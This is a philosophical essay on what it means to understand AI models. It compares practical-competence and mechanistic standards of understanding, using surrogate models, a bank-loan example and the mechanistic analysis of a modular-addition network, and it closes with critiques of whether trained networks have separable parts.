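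Kuorikoski and Ylikoski hold that understanding consists in this ability, and that the ability is not just a sign of some inner state. Ylikoski had already called understanding a behavioural concept in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (2009). Their reason is the way people judge each other's understanding. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands gears asks which way the last wheel will turn if another is added. The pupil may well need a good mental picture of the gears to answer, but the teacher judges the picture by the answers. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski also share de Regt's distrust of the feeling of understanding, and cite psychologists who found that people often overestimate how deeply they understand.

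On this account, the code model's user and the analyst can both get partial credit, because what-if questions can concern a system's parts and setting as well as its input. Anyone can test the user by asking what the model would do with a shorter list, and she may answer such questions well. But she may not be able to say what would happen if somebody removed a connection inside the network. The analyst could answer that question for closing strings, but could perhaps say very little about lists.

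Practical competence that includes the ability to answer what-if questions also involves some explanation. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski hold that a successful explanation conveys precisely this ability, and that the ability comes from knowing what depends on what, not just what regularly happens. A user who has noticed that long nested lists tend to come out wrong has the beginnings of an explanation only once she also knows that shortening the list would fix the problem. She can know this without ever having seen a circuit diagram of the model.

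A harder problem for the account is that anyone who has the code model can run it. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski count a person together with her tools as a single thinker. Their example is Thomas Schelling's model of a city as a checkerboard, on which two kinds of residents move if too few of their neighbours are of their own kind. Even when residents only want at least a third of their neighbours to be like them, the board ends up highly segregated. Nobody could reliably work this out in their head, but a sociologist with a computer can, so on their view the two together understand something about cities. By the same reasoning, a person with a copy of the code model would seem to understand it almost perfectly, since she can find out what it does with any input by running it.

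Their distinction between understanding *with* a model and understanding the model itself helps a little. They say that to understand a model, one must know how its properties change when its assumptions change, and be able to adapt it to new situations and judge which parts matter most. Pressing "run" gives only one answer at a time. But they also say that people come to understand models by toying with them, so pressing "run" often enough might lead to understanding. Being able to run the model is also of limited use for anticipating failures, because the person sees an output but not whether it is wrong, and she has to think of a troublesome input before she can try it.

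### Using: surrogate models

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that none of the usual theories of scientific explanation applies to neural networks, and denies that networks contain mechanisms in the philosophers' sense. He would like explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make opaque models comprehensible, to aim for understanding instead. He describes understanding in terms of success in using a system, with signs that include being able to fix it, improve it, profit from it or game it. Most people who depend on an AI model neither build it nor study it, and Páez has them in mind as well as engineers. He sets no single benchmark for understanding, because a doctor and a programmer need to do different things with the same model.

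For Páez, a successful user understands a model only if she can also identify its parts, or at least its main features, and see how they depend on one another well enough to use this knowledge. In an earlier paper, *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), he was stricter, holding that tinkering with inputs yields only weakly supported generalisations and that genuine what-if reasoning requires knowledge of how the model works. The code model's user might not meet his conditions for understanding.

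He recommends using a surrogate model, a simpler model that approximates a complex one, such as a short decision tree or a list of if-then rules. With a tree, the user follows the branches to see which features lead to which output, and can trace other branches to see what would have changed the output.

Suppose that a bank uses a network to decide on loans. Unknown to the staff, it approves an applicant exactly when her yearly income minus her debts is at least £20,000. (A real network's behaviour would be much messier.) The bank's customers all have debts of between £8,000 and £12,000. A consultant fits a surrogate with two rules to the network's past decisions:

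- If the applicant's income is £30,000 or more, approve.
- Otherwise, refuse.

The surrogate and the network can disagree only about customers with incomes between £28,000 and £32,000. If 5 per cent of customers are in that band, the two agree on at least 95 per cent of customers. A loan officer who has learned the rules can tell most customers what to expect.

The bank then opens a branch near a university, where applicants earn between £35,000 and £55,000 and owe £40,000 in student loans. The surrogate's two rules approve all of them. The network refuses them all, because even the highest earner has only £15,000 left after subtracting her debts. Agreement between the surrogate and the network has fallen from at least 95 per cent to zero, although neither has changed.

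The officer would also look for the wrong failures. Because debt does not appear in her rules, she would expect the network to lend to people who owe too much, and might double-check its approvals. But the network's real mistake could be refusing too many people. If graduates have to repay student loans only when they earn enough, many of the people it refuses would have been good customers, and she has no reason to suspect this.

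The surrogate was already misleading before the new branch opened. A customer with an income of £25,000 and debts of £10,000 is refused, as the rules predict. If she asks whether paying off half her debts would help, the officer will say no, but doing so would bring her income minus debts to exactly £20,000 and get her the loan. The old customers' debts varied so little that a surrogate could match nearly all the decisions without including debt. High agreement on familiar cases therefore does not guarantee correct answers about what would happen if details of those same cases changed.

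### Whether understanding can rest on falsehoods

Every useful surrogate, including the bank's, is false. Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who points out that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. One of his own examples, a short list of rules for predicting strokes, could support her argument, since it performed about as well as some much more complex models trained on the same data. A hospital with such a list might do better to use it instead of a complex model than to use it to understand one.

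Páez accepts that surrogates are false and, like de Regt, gives up factivity. He relies on the philosopher Catherine Elgin's view that a scientific model need only be "true enough". As Páez reports her view, a model can be true enough because it is approximately true, because it departs from the truth in ways that don't matter, or because it is wrong only in cases that nobody cares about. Whether it is true enough depends on its purpose. He compares surrogates to a subway map, which distorts distances so that passengers can read it but would be useless if it left out a line. Gordon (2019), in *Elgin on understanding*, notes that Elgin also thinks grasping a subject requires a certain kind of know-how.

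The usual argument for factivity relies on cases like Duncan Pritchard's example of a man who believes that vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring. The man plainly does not understand why it burned down. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newton's physics to investigate a collapsed bridge. Newton's physics is also strictly false, but it would be odd to deny that she understands the collapse.

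These cases conflict less than they seem to. Physicists know roughly how far Newton's laws depart from the truth, and for a bridge the departure is too small to matter. The man with the burnt house is wrong about what he would need to change to prevent another fire. The loan officer started out somewhat like the engineer, at least when she was only predicting decisions, but at the new branch she was more like the man, and nothing in the surrogate indicated that her situation had changed.

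Kuorikoski and Ylikoski take a middle position. They allow models to contain false assumptions, such as a city laid out like a checkerboard, but insist that the what-if inferences people draw from them be correct. Páez objects that nobody can verify many such inferences. For example, nobody can rerun the last century without its factories to see how the climate would have changed. This objection is weaker for AI models than for most things. The officer can find out what the bank's network would output if a customer halved her debts by changing one number and running it again. She cannot so easily check whether a refused customer would have repaid the loan, but that question is about the customer rather than the network. It therefore seems reasonable to require what-if inferences about a model's outputs to be true, whether or not the picture that produced them must also be true.

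The philosopher Will Fleisher defends simplified explanations of AI models as idealisations, like the frictionless surfaces in physics textbooks. Emily Sullivan agrees that an explanation can contain falsehoods without being faulty, but she argues that researchers must check whether each distortion is a successful idealisation or deceives users, and that several popular methods currently fail this check. The bank's surrogate leaves out debt, which amounts to assuming that debt makes no difference. This assumption was nearly harmless when predicting decisions about the old customers, but debt determined the decisions about the graduates.

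So a user needs to know where her surrogate is inaccurate. Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues, whom Páez quotes, warn that an approximation is at best incomprehensible and at worst misleading to a person who does not understand its limits. Páez agrees that a surrogate should be as faithful as possible, with its limitations fully disclosed. This is hard to achieve, since the consultant could have warned the officer about debt only if he had tested the network on people with unusual debts or had some other way of knowing that it used debt.

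### Whether the skill is understanding at all

Emily Sullivan raised a different objection in a 2018 paper, which Páez cites as an argument against the view that understanding is a skill. She grants that a person who understands why something happened has certain abilities, such as explaining it in her own words and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. But Sullivan thinks philosophers have confused these abilities with practical know-how. A person can understand why a potter has to centre the clay on the wheel before raising the walls of a vase without being able to centre it herself. Explaining and drawing conclusions are, in her view, abilities to form correct judgements. A good detective uses the same kind of ability to tell reliable witnesses from unreliable ones, and he gains ordinary knowledge of facts by doing so.

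If Sullivan is right, the kind of skill matters a great deal. Her argument hardly affects Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's account, because a what-if inference is a judgement. It counts more against Lenhard's idea that control is a kind of understanding. The code model's user has both kinds of skill. She is making a judgement when she expects a mistake in a long nested list, but she is more like the potter when she words her requests so that she gets good code without knowing what about her wording helps.

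Páez mostly describes successful use as a sign or evidence of understanding, so he could reply that the potter's skill is good evidence that she knows how clay behaves, even if the two are not the same thing. This reply is sensible, but it concedes that successful use doesn't guarantee understanding, because evidence can mislead. Some people get good results from a model by habit and could not say what would happen without the habit.

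Lenhard would probably disagree. He foresees the complaint that pragmatic understanding is not understanding in the strict sense, and compares it to the complaint that tacit knowledge is not knowledge. He thinks computer simulation is changing what scientists mean by "understanding". He may be right, but this doesn't help much with the practical question, because a user can't predict when the model will fail from her knack for wording requests alone, whatever we call that knack.

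### Luck and new cases

A record of success can also reflect luck rather than skill. A beginner playing with clay may happen to produce a vase, but that wouldn't show that she can make vases. Luck is harder to spot when the task is to predict whether a model will be correct and the model usually is. If the model fails on 3 per cent of cases, someone who always predicts "correct" has a 74 per cent chance of being right about ten completions in a row (0.97<sup>10</sup>). If half of the ten were failures, in random order, someone who tossed a coin for each would have about one chance in a thousand of a perfect score.

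A longer and better-balanced test can make luck an unlikely explanation, but it cannot show that the skill extends beyond the conditions in which the person acquired it. The loan officer succeeded with the old customers through her rules rather than luck. Those rules worked because everyone had similar debts, but she did not know that this was the reason.

Kieval and Westerblad could answer that methods which have worked before give people principled grounds for what to do next. They quote Dewey, who says we know that some methods of inquiry are better than others in the same way we know this about methods of surgery or farming. But a farmer who has mastered one valley's soil and weather has good grounds for planting as usual next spring and much weaker grounds for giving advice on another continent. Design rules are a better guide to new cases if engineers have already tried them on many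 different problems. An individual's feel for one model usually lacks that breadth, and some of it may no longer apply when the model is updated.

The practical standard requires skill on new cases, so how hard it is to meet depends on what "new" means. If any input the person has not seen counts as new, the standard is very easy to meet. Another customer with an income of £45,000 and debts of £9,000 is new to the loan officer, and her two rules work perfectly for him. But nobody could meet the standard if a case had to differ from earlier ones in every respect to count as new.

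A more useful definition is that a case is new when the person has not seen its outcome and it differs from the practised cases in a way that could change what the model does. Ideally, her rule of thumb and some rival account of the model also lead to different predictions for it. The graduates are new in this sense because "income decides" and "income minus debt decides" give opposite answers for all of them. For the code model's user, a nested list in another project may not be new in this sense, while a set of nested function calls probably is. Whoever runs the test should also fix the range of cases in advance. Otherwise a person who fails can say the case was too strange to count, and a person who passes may have done so because the cases selected were easy.

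This definition makes testing awkward, because the tester needs some idea of what could change the model's behaviour to choose new cases well, and that knowledge is part of what she is testing for. If the bank had tested its loan officer only on applicants from unfamiliar towns, with the usual debts, the officer would have passed easily. The tester can partly get around this problem by varying many features and seeing which ones alter the output.

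## The mechanistic standard: explaining a model by its parts

If the bank's loan officer could have looked inside the network and seen that it subtracts debts from income, she would have known that debt mattered before she met any graduates, without having to guess which features to vary. This is the main attraction of the mechanistic standard. The idea behind it is to explain a system by its parts and how they interact. Philosophers developed this idea for cells and brains, which, like trained networks, were not built from a plan.

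### What a mechanism is

Biologists seldom explain an event by deriving it from laws, as Hempel thought scientists do. They more often describe how something works. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of its examples is how a nerve cell signals to its neighbour. The first cell releases molecules, which drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, while releasing, drifting and binding are activities. A list of the entities alone would not explain the signal, because it would leave out what they do.

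A complete description also has no gaps. If a biologist can write A → B → C but cannot name the activity that the second arrow stands for, she does not yet know how B leads to C. Once she can name it, the description supports what-if inferences. For example, Machamer and colleagues infer that if a certain DNA base were different, and the cell made the protein in the usual way, the protein would bind more tightly. The inference assumes that everything else works as usual, which is easy to overlook but matters a great deal for AI models.

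Later definitions differ over details such as whether a mechanism has to work regularly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), many philosophers now accept a minimal definition, which requires only organised parts that are responsible for a phenomenon. A mechanism is therefore always *for* something. The code model has one for closing strings, another for counting brackets, and presumably many others that nobody has looked for.

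In 2007 Carl Craver proposed a test, known as mutual manipulability, for telling the parts of a mechanism from things that are merely nearby. Changing the part must change what the whole does, and changing what the whole does must change the part. When a woman runs, her leg muscles pass the test, because she stops if they are paralysed and they start contracting when she sets off. Her ponytail also starts to swing when she sets off, but it fails because cutting it off would not slow her down. The air around her fails too, since it stays much the same whether she runs or not, even though she would stop without it.

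An experimenter changes what a network does as a whole by changing its input. She gives the code model a string to close and sees which activations respond. Then she alters one of the responding components and sees whether the model still closes the string. Some components will respond to quotation marks without affecting the output, and others will be needed for every task the model does.

### Taking a network apart and rebuilding it

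In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described how scientists find mechanisms, mainly by decomposition and localisation. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, apply these methods, along with intervention and recomposition, to neural networks. Their main case is a study by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues of how InceptionV1, an image classification network, detects curves.

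Decomposition means breaking a behaviour down into smaller jobs. A system that detects curves might first find edges, then join the edges into short lines, then join those lines into curves. The researcher divides the behaviour rather than the network, because she could divide the network into its neurons and still not know what the jobs are.

Localisation means assigning each job to a part. For each neuron in the first five layers, Olah's team generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible. They labelled the neurons by what these images showed, grouped them into families, and traced the connections from the curve neurons back to the input. The part that does a job need not be one the programmers specified. For example, the curve circuit, which runs through five layers and has about 50,000 adjustable numbers, does not appear in the original code.

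Intervention means changing something to see what follows. A neuron that seems to detect curves might really respond to a few curved objects that were common in the training images. To rule this out, the team tested the neurons on artificial curves with different fills and colours, and the neurons still responded. Researchers can also intervene inside the network by ablation, which means removing a component's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero or to its average. They can change any number in a network exactly and then restore it, which biologists cannot do with a brain. Kästner and Crook give this as one reason to expect faster progress with networks than with brains.

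Recomposition means building a working version from the description. One member of the team set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following the structure they had found, and it responded to the same images much as InceptionV1 did. Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would probably have failed. It is harder to pass than a test of whether the description sounds right, because a detector built from a description with a gap in it would not work. But passing shows only that the described structure is enough to produce those responses to those images. The original circuit may do other things with images that nobody tested.

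All four methods assume that a network has parts with reasonably distinct jobs, which some researchers doubt.

### Kästner and Crook's argument from safety

Kästner and Crook think society needs this kind of research. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Testing cannot cover all the inputs that a model might meet.
2. Explanations of single outputs do not generalise to new cases.
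3. Knowledge of a model's functional organisation, meaning the organised activities of the parts that matter, does generalise to new cases.
4. So, where failures would be dangerous, making a model safe requires mechanistic interpretability.

Almost any useful model has too many possible inputs to test them all. Even a picture of 10 by 10 black or white dots has 2<sup>100</sup> possible versions, and a computer checking a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. Testing a sample is enough to estimate a failure rate, but the rate does not show which rare inputs cause disasters.

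Some popular tools explain single outputs. LIME, for example, fits a simple surrogate model around one decision and lists the features that mattered most in it. Other tools find a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. Both kinds of tool can greatly help a refused applicant, but they don't show how the network would treat a very different applicant.

The user of the code model fits neither premise, because she has not tested every input, and her expectation that long nested lists will come out wrong is not an explanation of one particular output. Even if all the premises are true, mechanistic knowledge could be just one of several good guides to new cases. To conclude that safety *requires* it, Kästner and Crook would also have to show that experience and selective testing are not good enough. They quote Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, under which people who oversee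 a high-risk system must "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, and take this to call for knowledge of its organisation. But the quoted passage does not mention internal parts, and an overseer with long practice might claim to satisfy it.

The argument depends most on the inference from a model's organisation to its behaviour on novel inputs. Kästner and Crook support it mainly with the image model CLIP, which tends to classify an object by a written label stuck to it rather than by the object itself. Researchers could explain this behaviour once they had found neurons that respond to both pictures and text. This one case shows that the inference can succeed, but it can also fail if the model processes a new input with parts that the analyst has not described, or if the described parts work as she expects but something else in the network overrides them.

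*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) makes this condition explicit in discussing Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. Feucht and colleagues found that the model uses a single base-ten addition mechanism both for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. This finding is a reason to trust the model with sums nobody has tried, but only insofar as the model keeps using that circuit and the circuit keeps controlling the output. The phrase "in the usual way" expresses the same condition in the DNA example. A diagram of the circuit cannot show that the condition holds for an untried input, so evidence is needed to establish whether mechanistic knowledge carries over to new cases.

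Kästner and Crook accept that mechanistic interpretability cannot precisely predict what a model will do once people use it in a particular social setting, and that it may be worth the resources only when the stakes are high. They hope that findings about one language model will often transfer to others, which would reduce the work needed for each model. They even see slowness as an advantage, because it would give politicians time to decide whether they want the technology.

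### Which explanations qualify

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) count an explanation of what happens inside an AI model as meeting the mechanistic standard only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers only the neural network. The software that picks a token from the network's probabilities, searches the web or runs code is part of what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the system. They admit that this limits what mechanistic explanations can do, since people interact with systems. If a chatbot counts the letters in "strawberry" by running a line of code, a perfect explanation of the network would show why it wrote that line, but not how running the line produced the count.

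An explanation is "ontic" if the things it mentions really exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi imagine someone saying that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation gives a chain of causes, but the aether does not exist. A useful fiction about a model is not ontic either, however well it predicts. This requirement breaks with de Regt, who allows explanations that rest on false pictures. It also rules out some respectable research. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) is not ontic, because its explanation relies on a hypothesised quantity, the efficiency of a circuit.

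A causal-mechanistic explanation gives every step from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" mentions only real things, but it does not qualify because it gives no steps. Naming a component's purpose or citing a correlation is not enough either. The user's generalisation about long lists does not meet this standard, and neither does the explanation of spelling mistakes by tokens, at least until someone describes what the network does with the tokens.

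An explanation is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. The averaging account of the bracket circuit is clearly falsifiable, because it would have counted against the account if the code model had handled lists of any length. No observation would count against the explanation that the model "got confused".

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways in which an explanation can be faithful to a model. A behaviourally faithful explanation gives the same outputs as the model, which is all a surrogate model aims to do. An explanatorily faithful explanation also has intermediate steps that match the model's activations at each layer. Suppose one calculator multiplies 6 by 7 by adding 7 six times, and another looks the answer up in a stored table. Each is a behaviourally faithful account of the other, but someone who mistook one for the other would be wrong about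 the effect of damaging an entry in the table.

### A network that adds on a clock

The best-known mechanistic explanation that comes close to meeting all these demands is of how a network does modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. If a clock has seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, then 5 + 4 = 2, because the count returns to 0 after 6. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a clock with 113 hours and a small network built like a language model, with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and then worked out how it added the pairs it had not seen.

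The method adds numbers by adding angles, which is easy to follow by hand on a clock with seven hours. Each number is 51.4 degrees further around the circle than the one before, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. These angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2.

The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, so it has to combine these. Two identities from school trigonometry show how:

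cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 5 and 4, the first gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), or about −0.22. The second gives about 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, so the network has now computed the answer's position but not yet the answer itself.

It must still choose among the seven possible answers. For each candidate c, at angle z, it computes

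cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

This is 1 if c sits exactly at the sum, and smaller if it sits anywhere else. The trouble is that it is not much smaller next door. The right answer, 2, scores 1, but 1 and 3 both score 0.62. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the network's remedy, which is to do the same addition on several circles that turn at different speeds. On a second circle, where each number sits at twice its original angle, 2 and 3 are much further apart. The network adds up the results from all the circles. With p hours on the clock, the score of answer c when adding a and b is

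score(c) = Σ<sub>k</sub> cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where k is the speed, or frequency, of each circle. For 5 + 4 with p = 7 and the frequencies 1 and 2, the scores are:

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
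| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second circle has raised the margin between the right answer and its nearest rivals from 0.38 to 1.60. A third circle, with frequency 3, would raise it to 3.5.

The real network used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and weighted them somewhat differently. On its 113-hour clock, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the right answer, but −0.990 at frequency 35. The table that turns numbers into activations supplies the sines and cosines. The attention heads and neurons approximate the products, and the output weights compare the result with each candidate.

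### How the researchers checked the account

The periodic patterns in the weights were suggestive, but Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. They measured the effects by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. Guessing at random among the 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73. The trained network's loss on unseen pairs was 0.00000024, so the probability it gave to the right answer was typically within about one part in four million of 1.

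When they removed any one of the five key frequencies from the scores, the loss rose sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they kept only the five key frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent. In another experiment, they kept only the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the sines and cosines of those frequencies, and the loss halved. Deleting only these ten directions raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

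They also tested the intermediate steps, as explanatory faithfulness requires. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency closely matched the activation. Replacing all 433 activations with the formulas' values raised the loss by only 3 per cent. This comes close to recomposition, since the researchers' formulas had replaced a large part of the network.

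When the researchers trained four more networks from different random starting points, each used the same method of adding angles on several circles, but with its own three or four frequencies. This gives some support to Kästner and Crook's hope that findings will transfer, though only at the right level of detail, since the general method applied to all five networks but specifics such as the use of frequency 35 did not.

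*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) recounts that Zhong and colleagues later called this method the Clock and found that some networks add by a different one, which they called the Pizza. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports a more recent claim that all these networks share one algorithm, which approximates the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about identifying a number from its remainders. So researchers can agree on every weight and every answer the networks give and still disagree about how many mechanisms there are.

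### Where the errors come from

The scores depend on a and b only through a + b − c. Adding 6 and 6 on the seven-hour clock, instead of 5 and 4, changes the right answer to 5 and moves the scores in the table round three places without changing their values. The right answer always scores 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.40, so the idealised algorithm has the same margin on all 49 inputs and never makes a mistake. The same holds for the 113-hour network's five weighted frequencies.

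*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves something similar for idealised networks built out of waves, whose accuracy becomes perfect as the number of neurons approaches infinity. This is an impressive result about an algorithm, but it doesn't help predict which inputs a real network will get wrong, because any errors must come from what the description leaves out.

Suppose another part of the seven-hour network adds 1.8 to the score for the answer 3 whenever the input is 5 + 4. That answer then scores 2.2 and the right answer still scores 2, so the network gets the sum wrong. The formula shows how much interference the network can withstand, and that it could withstand much less without its second frequency. It also suggests that most errors would be off by one, provided the interference did not favour any particular answer. But it cannot show which inputs the interference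 affects, so it could not be used to predict the error at 5 + 4.

In the real network, the five waves account for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores. The other 5 per cent is slightly harmful on balance. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's own scores with the sum of the five waves, the loss fell to about a fifth. This hardly matters in the finished network because the margins are so large.

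Memorisation mattered a great deal earlier in training. The network showed grokking, in which a network learns its training examples early but fails on new ones until much later, when its performance on them improves sharply. For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, it memorised the pairs it was given. Between then and about pass 9,400, it built the circuit for adding angles, but its performance on unseen pairs stayed poor until the next phase, when training removed most of the memorised solution. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised part as noise that had been drowning out the general algorithm.

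An analyst who examined the network at pass 9,000 could have found the circuit and confirmed that it adds correctly, but she would have been badly wrong to conclude from this that the network would do well on new pairs.

A defender of the mechanistic standard can reply that this analyst had not met it, because she had described only half of what produced the answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* hypothesises that only two kinds of circuit matter for this task, the general one and the memorised one. If so, an analyst who knew both could have foreseen the failures. This reply is fair, but it means that the standard requires her to know a mechanism and also to know that she has missed nothing important. Ablation is the natural way to check. If she had deleted everything except the general circuit at pass 9,000, the network would have done better on unseen pairs, and she could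 have concluded that something else was interfering.

However, ablation can reveal interference only on the inputs a researcher tries. Nanda and colleagues could try all 12,769 pairs of numbers that their network can receive. Their unusually complete explanation therefore comes from a case in which Kästner and Crook's premise about testing is false, because anyone could have found the network's failures by running it on every input. Nobody can run a large language model on every input to check that the parts an explanation leaves out are harmless.

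In the code model's bracket circuit, by contrast, the algorithm itself is flawed, and a person can see the flaw from a description of the algorithm. Knowing a model's mechanism lets people predict failure most directly when the mechanism is wrong for the task.

### What the reader of a circuit must be able to do

A person needs considerable skill to acquire and use mechanistic knowledge, even though the mechanistic standard seems to require only the knowledge itself. Every weight in the modular-addition network was available from the start, but Nanda worked out the algorithm after Tom Lieberum, one of his co-authors, noticed that the activations rose and fell in regular waves. Someone unfamiliar with Fourier analysis, the mathematics of breaking a pattern down into waves, could have studied the same numbers for a year without finding the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis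 took a lot of manual effort and that larger models would require automated methods.

Kästner and Crook list similar skills in their account of the curve detectors. Besides knowing the mathematics of networks, the researchers had to judge what to measure, form a hypothesis that would explain what they saw, and sense which experiment might prove it wrong. Some of this skill can be passed on. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applies Nanda and colleagues' method of finding waves in the activations to a different kind of network, which does modular addition with pictures of numbers. The practical standard requires this kind of skilled use on a new case.

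Understanding a finished explanation still takes skill. A student might memorise the formula for the scores and calculate every entry in the table. But if she does not notice that a and b appear only as a sum, she will not realise that every input has the same margin. Seeing this without working through all 49 cases takes the skill that de Regt's criterion of intelligibility demands. The mechanistic standard therefore includes some practical competence, though with the explanation rather than the model.

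Ayonrinde and Jaburi insist that the parts in an explanation be real, but they reach a related conclusion, that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and on what she wants to do. Someone who needs a guarantee about a dangerous system needs more precision than someone who wants to adjust a chatbot's tone. For most purposes, "it adds angles on several circles" explains the network better than a list of 512 activations. But an engineer looking for the source of a rare error might need to study the 79 neurons that the simple formulas matched poorly.

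## Whether trained networks have parts that can be explained separately

Most neurons in the modular-addition network each worked with a single frequency, so Nanda and colleagues could describe one group of neurons at a time and then combine the descriptions. If larger networks can't be divided this way, nobody can meet the mechanistic standard for them, however good the tools become. Several critics think they can't, for quite different reasons.

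### Causes made of numbers

Páez argues that neural networks contain no mechanisms. Neurons pass each other numbers, not physical quantities such as momentum, so he thinks it is only an analogy to say that one neuron causes another to activate. The computer running the network does contain real causes, but he sees no way to match events in its chips to the network's operations. He adds, following Juan Durán, that each run of the same program can use different physical elements.

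This argument suits Wesley Salmon's account of causation, in which a cause passes on something physical, as one billiard ball passes momentum to another. James Woodward's less demanding account says, roughly, that one thing causes another if changing the first, without interfering with the second in any other way, changes the second. Activations meet this condition. Gao and colleagues gave an ordinary model a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then altered the activations that represented the type of mark. The model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. Durán's point doesn't undermine this result. Similarly, changing a customer's bank balance changes what she can withdraw, even if the bank stores the balance on different machines on different days.

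Páez acknowledges that a theory like Woodward's would suit networks better than the theories he criticises, partly because it does not require mechanisms. But if activations are causes in Woodward's sense, and their organisation produces a behaviour, they form a mechanism under the minimal definition.

Páez also claims that nobody can verify a network's weights, because many different settings would fit the training data equally well. If an engineer swaps two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, the network gives exactly the same outputs, so no amount of data could show which arrangement it has. But anyone with the model's file can read the weights without having to work them out from the outputs. Customers of a company that keeps its weights secret can't, so for them Páez is right in practice, though only because the company withholds the file.

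Páez's more serious point is that the effect of changing one input to a network depends on the values of all the others. If the same is true of the network's internal parts, it may be impossible to describe what any part does on its own.

### Entangled parts

A mechanic can explain a car's radiator without saying much about its headlights, because the two work independently. In *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, Stein doubts that networks are like this. Several philosophers have argued that systems with a complex enough structure are hard to break down into separate parts, and networks seem to be that complex. So either networks are simpler than they look, or the field's leading results are not really mechanistic explanations. Stein takes the second view, based on empirical evidence and case studies that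 the abstract doesn't name.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which compares circuits for different tasks in language models, offers some evidence for his view. When the parts were whole attention heads and blocks of neurons, circuits for the same task were consistent, but circuits for unrelated tasks used largely the same parts. When the parts were single neurons, circuits differed between tasks but were no longer consistent within a task, so neither kind of part reliably did one job.

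Even the code model, which Gao and colleagues trained to have few connections, is more entangled than its diagrams suggest. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only 9 of them. The bracket circuit uses six channels, which have 283 connections. The researchers left 59 minor parts, which have another 1,217 connections, out of their description. They thought it would be hard to trace this circuit without already having examples of the task.

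Stein's choice between two conclusions may be too stark, though, because a network can have parts that can be explained separately for one behaviour and not for another. Gao and colleagues froze everything outside the string-closing circuit at its average activation and showed that the other connections hardly matter for this task on these inputs, though they admit that this is an imperfect test. The parts also need not be neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how researchers in the 1990s explained small networks that read text one item at a time. They sorted the networks' activations into a few states and described how each item moved the network from one state to another.

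### A patchwork instead of a rule

In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn has almost the opposite worry, that a network's parts may have too little to do with each other. He compares such a network to a student who has memorised that 7 + 5 = 12 but can't use this to work out 8 + 5.

Freeborn thinks networks end up like this by default. A large network can fit its training data in many ways, and can even memorise labels assigned at random. Training changes the weights a little at a time, so it tends to find local fixes before it finds a general rule. Once the network gets every training example right, the training objective does nothing more to favour a rule. He concludes that general rules emerge only if something favours simpler solutions and the subject has a simple regularity to find. Modular addition met both conditions, with simpler solutions favoured by weight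 decay, a penalty on large weights. Without weight decay, such networks go on memorising indefinitely. He contrasts this with a study by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that large language models do ordinary arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", including neurons that activate when one of the numbers falls in a certain range.

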